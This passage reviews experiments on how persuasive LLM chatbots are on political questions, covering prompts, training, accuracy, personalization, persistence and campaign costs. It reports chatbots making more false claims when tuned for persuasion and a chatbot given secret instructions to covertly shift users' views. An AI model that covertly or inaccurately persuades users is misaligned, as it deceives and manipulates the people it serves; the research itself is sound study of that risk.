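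Training the models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations added almost nothing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the reverse among 835 American participants, who read texts instead of chatting. Training a model on persuasive arguments raised its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on which of two arguments had persuaded more people added nothing. But with about 170 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it is weak evidence against the much larger British result.

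Hackenburg's team also compared eight prompts. The most persuasive told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners regard well, appealing to the listener's moral values and sympathetically drawing out their experiences, did worse than the bare instruction. Adapting arguments to the individual added less than a point. The team estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across everything they tested. Among people who disagreed at the start, the estimated shift was 26.5 points.

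### More claims, more errors

The team counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Prompts that led a model to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. They then had an LLM with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The LLM rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

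Chatbots were less accurate in the more persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received the facts-and-evidence prompt, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive settings, a conversation contained about 22 claims, and six or seven of them (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model runs out of good facts when it has to produce two dozen for one side of an argument. The loss was not inevitable, since the training that imitated persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points without making the models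 less persuasive.

This matters for resilience because an operator who wants only the most persuasive chatbot, with no intent to deceive, may get one that misinforms people.

### Candidates and advertisements

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) moved from policy questions to elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stay respectful, keep to the facts and tailor its arguments to people's stated preferences. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

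A chatbot that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. A smaller effect is to be expected in the United States, where nearly everyone already had a firm view of both candidates. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments based on facts worked better than discussing the candidates' personalities.

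The models made some false claims despite instructions to be truthful, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with real campaign material in the same experiment, which neither Hackenburg's team nor Lin's did. This was the first of two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which together had 19,145 American participants and tested seven models. On in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, the subject of Chen, Kalla and colleagues' 2025 trial, conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, whereas the British experiments measured changes in rating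 points.

The researchers also planned a comparison on raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video. They substituted an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants, and got 5.9 points for the video against 13.6 for the chatbots. In both comparisons, the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. The chatbots clearly persuaded more people per encounter, but each encounter took longer.

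Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least. In the second experiment, where chatbots always argued against the participant's view, every model was better at moving people towards the liberal position than the conservative one. This may be a property of the models, or participants who started out conservative may have been easier to persuade on these two issues.

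### Do more facts persuade better?

Chen, Kalla and Le copied the facts-and-evidence prompt from the British experiments and found no overall benefit. But the prompt's effect varied widely between models, as the second experiment shows. The figures are changes in the share of people who held the view the chatbot argued for.

| Model | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
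| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of the disagreement with Hackenburg's team seems to come from the choice of models. The facts-and-evidence prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive in the British experiments, but it made two later OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, much less persuasive in the American ones. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, and opinions shifted more in conversations with more urging. The facts-and-evidence prompt may have left less room for this. But the urging may also be a result of persuasion instead of a cause, if a chatbot suggests signing a petition because the person is already coming round.

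The American researchers also found that how heavily a conversation relied on sources and numbers had almost no relation to how much the person's opinion changed. Hackenburg's team had found a strong relation, but it compared the averages of groups that had received different prompts. A prompt can raise a group's average even when the differences between conversations within the group mainly reflect differences between the participants.

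Lin's team found a different kind of evidence that facts persuade. When they forbade the model to use facts, it became less persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le object that such a ban may make a model worse at everything. Even if the ban is a fair test, a chatbot may need some facts to persuade without benefiting from more and more of them. If a tracker tested only one model with one prompt, a change in the model could therefore look like a change in the public.

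### Chatbots against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that compared LLMs directly with people. It found no significant difference in persuasiveness. The pooled estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the LLMs, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This estimate measures only the difference between LLMs and human persuaders, so it would be close to zero whether both were very persuasive or neither was.

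Only seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates, met the team's criteria. About three quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies instead of chance. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single written messages, mostly by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When the team considered the type of model, the subject and the format together, the estimates were much higher for conversations than for single messages, but fitting that many factors to 12 data points can easily produce a spurious pattern.

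Later experiments used newer models and stronger human opponents. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win up to £1,000, but they still moved people 4.6 points less than the AI did. The 275 human persuaders in the first two studies also included ordinary people and the winners of a persuasion tournament, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

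The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The study tested only typed conversation, which suits a chatbot better than in-person canvassing or live debate would.

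Participants could not tell when the AI or the humans were giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up". People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A voter who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot weigh each one the way people do in a headline test.

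### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. In the best-known example, which predates most of the experiments above, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the study covered 2,190 believers, whose belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false. Costello and colleagues report that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

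The result surprised many psychologists, who thought evidence couldn't change such beliefs because they met emotional or social needs. Later trials have mostly supported it, though with smaller effects. The effects in the two original experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, while the average across nine trials was 0.45, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

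Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why AI persuasion works by removing possible causes one at a time. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they told some people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange to others as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or told the AI to inform instead of persuade. None of these changes made much difference. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoned argument weakened the effect substantially.

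A single AI message that responded to the participant's own reasons for their belief worked about as well as a full dialogue. At least for conspiracy theories, conversation may therefore help mainly by letting the AI learn what a person thinks. The researchers suggest that people could be as persuasive as the AI if they had the same evidence to hand. Few people have it, since a believer may bring up any detail of any theory.

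DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk Americans out of common misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased, which is different from knowing that it was trying to persuade them. This offers some protection against a slanted chatbot, but it also means that someone can make a chatbot's accurate corrections less persuasive by accusing it of bias.

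Other researchers have used chatbots to persuade people into conspiracy beliefs, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note.

### How quickly the effect fades

Several teams questioned their participants again later, and the table shows how much of the original effect remained. The figure for Lin's American experiment comes from PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
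|---|---|---|
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion*, side test on social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues' 2025 trial on college tuition | One month | About 40% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Some weeks | About a third |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |
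| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, policy issues | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

More than half of the shift in political opinions disappeared within about a month, but the loss then seems to slow. If 60% of the effect vanished every month, about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵) and practically nothing after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

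The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. Still, it suggests that persistence measured at one month would overstate how much of the effect remains at the end of a long campaign, while extrapolating from that measurement at a constant rate of decay would understate it.

The conspiracy dialogues stand out for how long their effects lasted. One possible explanation is that believers who learn that a favourite piece of evidence is wrong rarely hear a rebuttal of the correction, whereas people whose views on immigration have shifted soon hear the usual arguments again from friends and the news. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

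### From opinions to actions

In most of these experiments, researchers paid volunteers to attend to one conversation with a chatbot and then asked for their opinions. People who sign up to discuss politics with a chatbot may be unusually open to it, and their answers may partly reflect what they think the researchers want. Effects that last for months are hard to explain by a wish to please the researchers alone, but a higher rating in a survey may not affect whether or how someone votes.

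Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour by having chatbots ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Compared with a chat about something neutral, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 points in the second.

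Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signatures (0.05). The facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the weakest of eight at getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix several techniques, such as helping people plan exactly when they would act, was the best at getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

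Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A campaign could therefore get more of its supporters to act without changing average opinion, and a survey of attitudes would not detect this.

Donations followed a similar pattern at first. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A chatbot raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the choice again about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition and giving away a few pence of a bonus are small commitments, and it is unclear whether the results would carry over to voting.

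No published trial appears to have had the same voter talk to chatbots from both sides, as might happen in a contested election. If the two were equally persuasive, average opinion might hardly move, but the voter would hear twice as many false claims as from one chatbot. In the most persuasive settings of the British experiments, that would mean about 13 false claims instead of six or seven.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

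Outside a survey, a chatbot can discuss a subject only if the user raises it or the chatbot brings it up uninvited. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested persuasion under these conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, probably the most realistic experiment so far. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 of them entered the trial.

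For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would come up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

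The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a $1,500 monthly payment shifted by about 1 percentage point with the hidden persuasion, too little to distinguish from zero, and by about 21 points with the open conversation.

One reason is that basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations overall. The researchers had chosen the subject because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but only a third of the targeted users had encountered it after five weeks. The team then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, which raised the share to 60%.

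The rarity of hidden arguments only partly explains their weak effect. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. When the researchers directed people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to praise it, opinion shifted by 0.168 standard deviations. Sustained attention to a subject seems to account for much of the difference, even when the chatbot conceals its aim.

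Users with the secretly persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly, because arguing harder would make the effort easier to detect.

That conclusion depends on how the chatbot worked. The researchers deliberately gave it restrained instructions and, unlike Hackenburg's team, did not train it to be persuasive. They also tested one fairly obscure policy, and they expected opinion on it to be easier to change than opinion on abortion or a presidential candidate. A company that tilted its answers only when users asked about politics would not need artificial openings, but such questions are a small share of use. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week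 of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited in the study.

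## How much personalization adds

The chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* knew something about many of its users from the start, because the researchers had asked people who already used AI to import a profile from their usual chatbot. They did this in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether the profiles made the hidden arguments more persuasive. Other experiments have tested personalization directly, which means adapting a message to data about the individual who receives it. Their results seem to range from almost nothing to an 81% improvement, partly because the word covers four different practices:

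- Demographic targeting adapts a message to facts such as age, education or party.
- Personality or value matching adapts it to the recipient's character or moral outlook, for example with a livelier version for extraverts.
- Answering stated reasons means asking people why they hold a view and then arguing against those reasons.
- Memory means drawing on what an assistant has learned about a user over months of conversation.

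All four help only if different people respond to different messages. Suppose half of a campaign's audience is young, and message A moves the young by 10 points and the old by 6, while message B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves opinion by 8 points on average, and matching messages to age moves it by 10. But if A works better than B on both groups, the campaign should send A to everyone, and knowing people's ages doesn't help. Many earlier studies suggest that people of different backgrounds respond to political messages in broadly similar ways, as Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*.

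### Where the 81% comes from

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 Americans debated online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another participant. Some GPT-4 opponents and some human opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

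The table compares how much people ended up agreeing with their opponents. The last column shows how each change in odds would move a share that started at 50%.

| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds | 95% interval | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | Human without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with data | GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 60% |
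| GPT-4 without data | Human without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| Human with data | Human without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |

The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with an AI. The effect of the data alone is 48.7% (second row) and is not statistically significant. The original article reported it as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but in September 2026 the researchers found a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *Author Correction* that the comparison cannot establish whether personalization gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

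Later papers have described the comparison inaccurately. Dalmiere and colleagues, who used the result to plan the size of their experiment, call it "an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization". That wording attributes the whole difference between GPT-4 and a human to personalization, and it confuses odds with probability.

### From odds to percentage points

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance has odds of 1, and an 80% chance has odds of 4. To apply an odds ratio to a starting share p:

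new share = (odds ratio × p) ÷ (1 − p + odds ratio × p)

An odds ratio of 1.81 raises a share of 50% to about 64%, a rise of 14 percentage points. It raises a share of 10% to about 17%, and a share of 90% to about 94%. The share grows by about 81% only when it starts very small, as in a rise from 1% to 1.8%.

In the debates, the share is the proportion of people who end up above a given point on the agreement scale. If half of those who debated a human finished on their opponent's side, about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 with personal data would do so. Salvi and colleagues also report the 64% as how often GPT-4 with this data would be more persuasive than a human, leaving out ties. The figure does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

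### The 0.43-point estimate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared chatbots that had personal data with chatbots that did not. On average, the data increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. That is about a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved opinion.

The researchers tried three methods, none of which added more than a point. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the model's instructions. Another trained models on conversations, about half of which came with that information and nine other facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The last gave the same information to the reward model that chose among the chatbot's draft replies.

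These results conflict less than they appear to. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.43 points is about 0.014 standard deviations. The usual conversion between the two kinds of measure is:

ln(odds ratio) = difference in standard deviations × π ÷ √3

This gives an odds ratio of about 1.03, or a 3% rise in odds, which is just inside the interval of −2.9% to +127.6% for GPT-4 with data compared with GPT-4 without it. That interval is wide because each group had only about 150 people. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.32 standard deviations, or 10 points on such a scale. The British experiments had tens of thousands of participants and give a much more precise estimate, so 0.43 points is the better guide to what basic data add to a conversation.

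Personal data may still have helped more in the debates. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. A chatbot that makes many claims over seven exchanges can cover most of the arguments that might appeal to anyone. Salvi and colleagues found no clear difference in style between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data, and suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. Unusually, participants also argued for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to end up more convinced of that side.

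### Targeting by group

Political campaigns adapted messages to groups of voters, a practice usually called microtargeting, long before they had LLMs. It attracted wide attention after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that microtargeting had an advantage that depended on the issue. Only microtargeting clearly shifted views on an immigration policy, while even randomly chosen messages shifted views on universal basic income.

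Hackenburg and Margetts then had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues for Americans whose details it received in real time. Messages that used the recipient's true details moved opinion by 4.83 points on average, compared with 6.20 points for messages written without any details. The difference was not statistically significant. Messages that used nine facts about the recipient worked no better than those that used one. GPT-4 may reduce groups to stereotypes, and people were 3 percentage points more likely to guess that a tailored message came from an AI. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customized messages over a single generic one, although both shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 points.

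### Matching personality

Studies that match messages to personality have reported more success. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than non-personalized messages, across four studies with 1,788 participants. The outcomes included how persuasive people thought a message was and how much they said they would pay or donate, which are imperfect guides to how far a message changes minds or behaviour.

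Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also relied on ratings and described their effects as rather small. They estimated that perfectly matching advertisements to personality, compared with a typical mismatch, would lead an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 (2.5 percentage points) to find them persuasive. Compared with the worst possible mismatch, the gain would be 11.4 points. A campaign without personality data would not normally send each person the worst possible message, so the smaller figure is closer to what the data add.

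Warning people about personalized messages may not cancel their persuasive advantage. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-ups that told people an advertisement might be targeting their personality, and the targeted advertisements remained more persuasive (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### When the profile is wrong

Real campaigns work from databases that contain mistakes. When Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false details about some recipients, its messages moved opinion by only 3.12 points, compared with 6.20 for the message written without any details. If correct data add 0.43 points and false data subtract 3.08, personalization stops helping on average once about one profile in eight is wrong. This estimate is rough because it combines experiments on conversations and on written messages.

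Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, measured actual donations. In two studies with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited someone quite different.

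In the first study, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The gain was about a quarter of a cent per post. The AI-written posts were the same in both studies, so better tailoring by the AI cannot explain why personalization helped only in the second. The second study also replaced the behavioural scientists who wrote the human posts with members of the public writing for people like themselves. That may have made personalization more effective, or the difference may be chance. Readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

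### Answering a person's own reasons

The best evidence for personalization comes from arguments that respond to what people say they believe. In the experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, an LLM asked participants about a political view they held deeply and identified the belief they described as central to it. Some participants then read a factual argument against that belief, and others read one against a relevant belief they had not mentioned. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they addressed for at least a week, but arguments against the central belief changed people's overall attitudes more, and for longer. The comparison does not show whether arguments against the central belief would also work better than the strongest generic argument on the subject.

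This seems hard to reconcile with the gain of only 0.43 points from giving chatbots people's written explanations in advance. A likely reason for the small gain is that people give their reasons when they defend their views in conversation, so even a chatbot that starts with no data can respond to them. The 0.43 points would then measure only the value of knowing those reasons a few minutes earlier. This explanation fits Costello and colleagues' finding on conspiracy theories that one message answering a person's own reasons worked about as well as a full dialogue.

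A chatbot could also use signals that people don't mean to give. For *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Participants' ratings moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations in which it received these signals and 26% of those in which it did not. The share doubled, although the odds ratio is 3.2. With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller. When the chatbot received the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so the instructions may account for some of the difference.

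### Memory and trust

The experiment closest to everyday use of a chatbot with memory was about personal advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and neither for a third.

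People in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent, and personalization had no significant effect on either. On the first day, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember that day, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. People revealed more about themselves over the five days, and disclosures increased faster in the memory group. Memory could therefore give a later persuader more personal information to use, even if it does not make the chatbot more influential at first.

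Five days is much shorter than the years someone might spend using an assistant, and the chatbot was not trying to change anyone's politics. Velez and colleagues studied political persuasion over a longer period. Average trust in their chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in the four weeks before the hidden arguments began. Those arguments moved people who trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and people who didn't by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The total effect was only 0.034, so the imported profiles probably added little.

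No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an assistant arguing for a political position could draw on months of a user's real history. Unlike a list of demographic facts, such a history could reveal that someone has just lost a job, whose opinion they respect and which arguments have changed their mind before. It is unclear whether using these details would make a model more persuasive or just make it seem intrusive.

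### Choosing whom to contact

Personal data can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, even if everyone it contacts gets the same message. Most experiments on tailoring leave this out, because they assign people to messages at random and compare averages. In the British experiments, the average conversation moved people who had initially disagreed by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. Suppose a campaign can reach 5% of a country:

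| Approach | Average effect on those reached | Immediate change across the country |
|---|---|---|
| Random people, same approach for all | 9.4 points | 0.47 points |
| Random people, tailored arguments | 9.8 points | 0.49 points |
| Only people who disagree, same approach for all | 15.2 points | 0.76 points |

In the table, selecting whom to contact adds more than ten times as much as tailoring, and it requires only one fact about each person. The table probably overstates the benefit of selection, since people who disagree have more room to move on the scale and may be less willing to talk to the campaign's chatbot. Whom to contact also depends on the goal. When chatbots asked people to sign petitions, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

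Targeting can also do harm that an average hides. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that research on digital platforms has focused on average effects and often neglected the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but did affect particular groups. Researchers who examine many groups will find some differences by chance, so such results need to be replicated. But if a campaign kept home 2% of the voters from a minority that made up 5% of a country's voters, and affected nobody else, turnout would fall by only 0.1%.

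## How well past research predicts AI persuasion

Nobody has measured how AI persuasion affects the opinions of a whole country, so any forecast has to use numbers from older campaigns and survey experiments. Some of the older numbers for the terms in the accounting identity (population effect = reach × persuasive effect × persistence) probably still hold for AI, and others may not. The identity leaves out spread from person to person, which has to be checked separately.

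### Reach

Past influence operations mostly failed to reach the people they needed to persuade. In 2016, for example, 1% of American Twitter users received 70% of the Russian posts. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach generally varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A message that moves a million people by 1 point has 50 times the total effect of one that moves 10,000 people by 2 points.

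Using AI to write posts faster does not bring them readers, so the low reach of earlier influence operations is a reasonable guide to operations that use AI only for writing. It is a worse guide to chatbots, because people go to them with their own questions. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter Free Systems, analysed Anthropic's data on American conversations in April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about 0.5% of them, about the same share as home furnishing. In eight states with May primaries, the share rose by about a fifth relative to 22 states that voted later. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

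The share of conversations that count as political depends on the definition. According to Anthropic's figures for late September, which Velez and colleagues cite, about 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Single issues come up less often than politics as a whole. On the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

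Even if only 0.5% of conversations are political, they could involve many people. Someone who talks to a chatbot ten times a week has 100 conversations in the ten weeks before an election. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of being political, that person would have about a 39% chance of having at least one. But people who follow politics probably account for most political conversations, and Pew found only 8% of adults using chatbots for election information. Velez and colleagues note that the most politically engaged people are usually the hardest to persuade.

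### Persistence and spread

Past research seems to be best at predicting how long AI persuasion lasts. In Chen and colleagues' trial on college tuition, the effects of a campaign video and a chatbot conversation faded about equally over five weeks. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week.

Much less is known about whether the effects of repeated messages add up. Baum and colleagues concluded that detecting accumulation from several doses of partisan media would require an unrealistic number of participants. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no growing effect, but participants with the secretly persuasive chatbot averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income. The effect was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening to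 raise the subject within the last day (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had done so within the last week (0.059). This would be expected if the effect of a passing mention fades within days, but the researchers chose these groups after the fact.

The chatbot experiments measure the participant's opinion and stop there. If every point of change in the people a campaign persuades directly produces s points of change in others, who pass it on at the same rate, the total is:

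total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − s)

Spread adds a quarter to the direct effect if s is 0.2, doubles it if s is 0.5, and multiplies it by ten only if s is about 0.9. The feedback loops that Yang and colleagues describe could raise s, because chatbots may learn from what persuaded people write, but nobody has estimated by how much.

### What a persuaded voter costs

The persuasive effect is the hardest factor to carry over, because nearly all the chatbot estimates come from surveys. Chen and colleagues tried to work out what those estimates would mean for a campaign's budget. In two experiments with a total of 10,417 Americans, they compared chatbots built on Anthropic's Claude models with campaign videos. The second, in March 2025, used short campaign advertisements, and the table shows how many percentage points the chatbots and the advertisements each changed support.

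| Position argued for | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 19.1 | 20.3 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| No rise in the minimum wage to $15 | 9.7 | 12.5 |

Averaged over the three issues, the two were about equally persuasive, so the comparison came down to the price of reaching people.

For advertisements, Chen and colleagues started from the first experiment, in which a video raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 points five weeks later. They assumed that 1% of this effect would survive in the real world, which leaves 0.05 points, or 0.0005 of a supporter per view. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 views on YouTube cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents each:

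$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

For chatbots, they assumed that the full 5 points would survive. A conversation on Prolific cost $2.39, including the participant's payment and the model:

$2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48 per persuaded voter

Unpaid conversations from the Meta advertisements cost $3.68 each, or $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per persuaded voter. The $53 figure counts everyone who wrote at least one message. Counting only people who wrote at least two would raise it to about $73.

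A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of a tuition policy, not a vote for a candidate. The 5-point figure is also cautious, since the five-week effect in the detailed results is about 7 points for both the video and the chatbot. Using 7 points would cut all these costs by more than a quarter without changing their order.

### Unequal assumptions

The lab-to-field ratio is a message's real-world effect divided by its effect in a survey experiment. Chen and colleagues used a ratio of 1% for advertisements, the lowest of a set of expert guesses that ranged up to 60% and had a median of 14%. They chose the lowest because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts are overconfident about what persuades people. But they used 100% for chatbots, which they acknowledge could overstate how well chatbots work, and the ranking depends on that ratio.

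The table recalculates the cost per persuaded voter with different ratios.

| Lab-to-field ratio | YouTube advertisement | Chatbot, Prolific | Chatbot, Meta with $1 payment | Chatbot, Meta unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800 | $5,300 | $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 | $380 | $530 |
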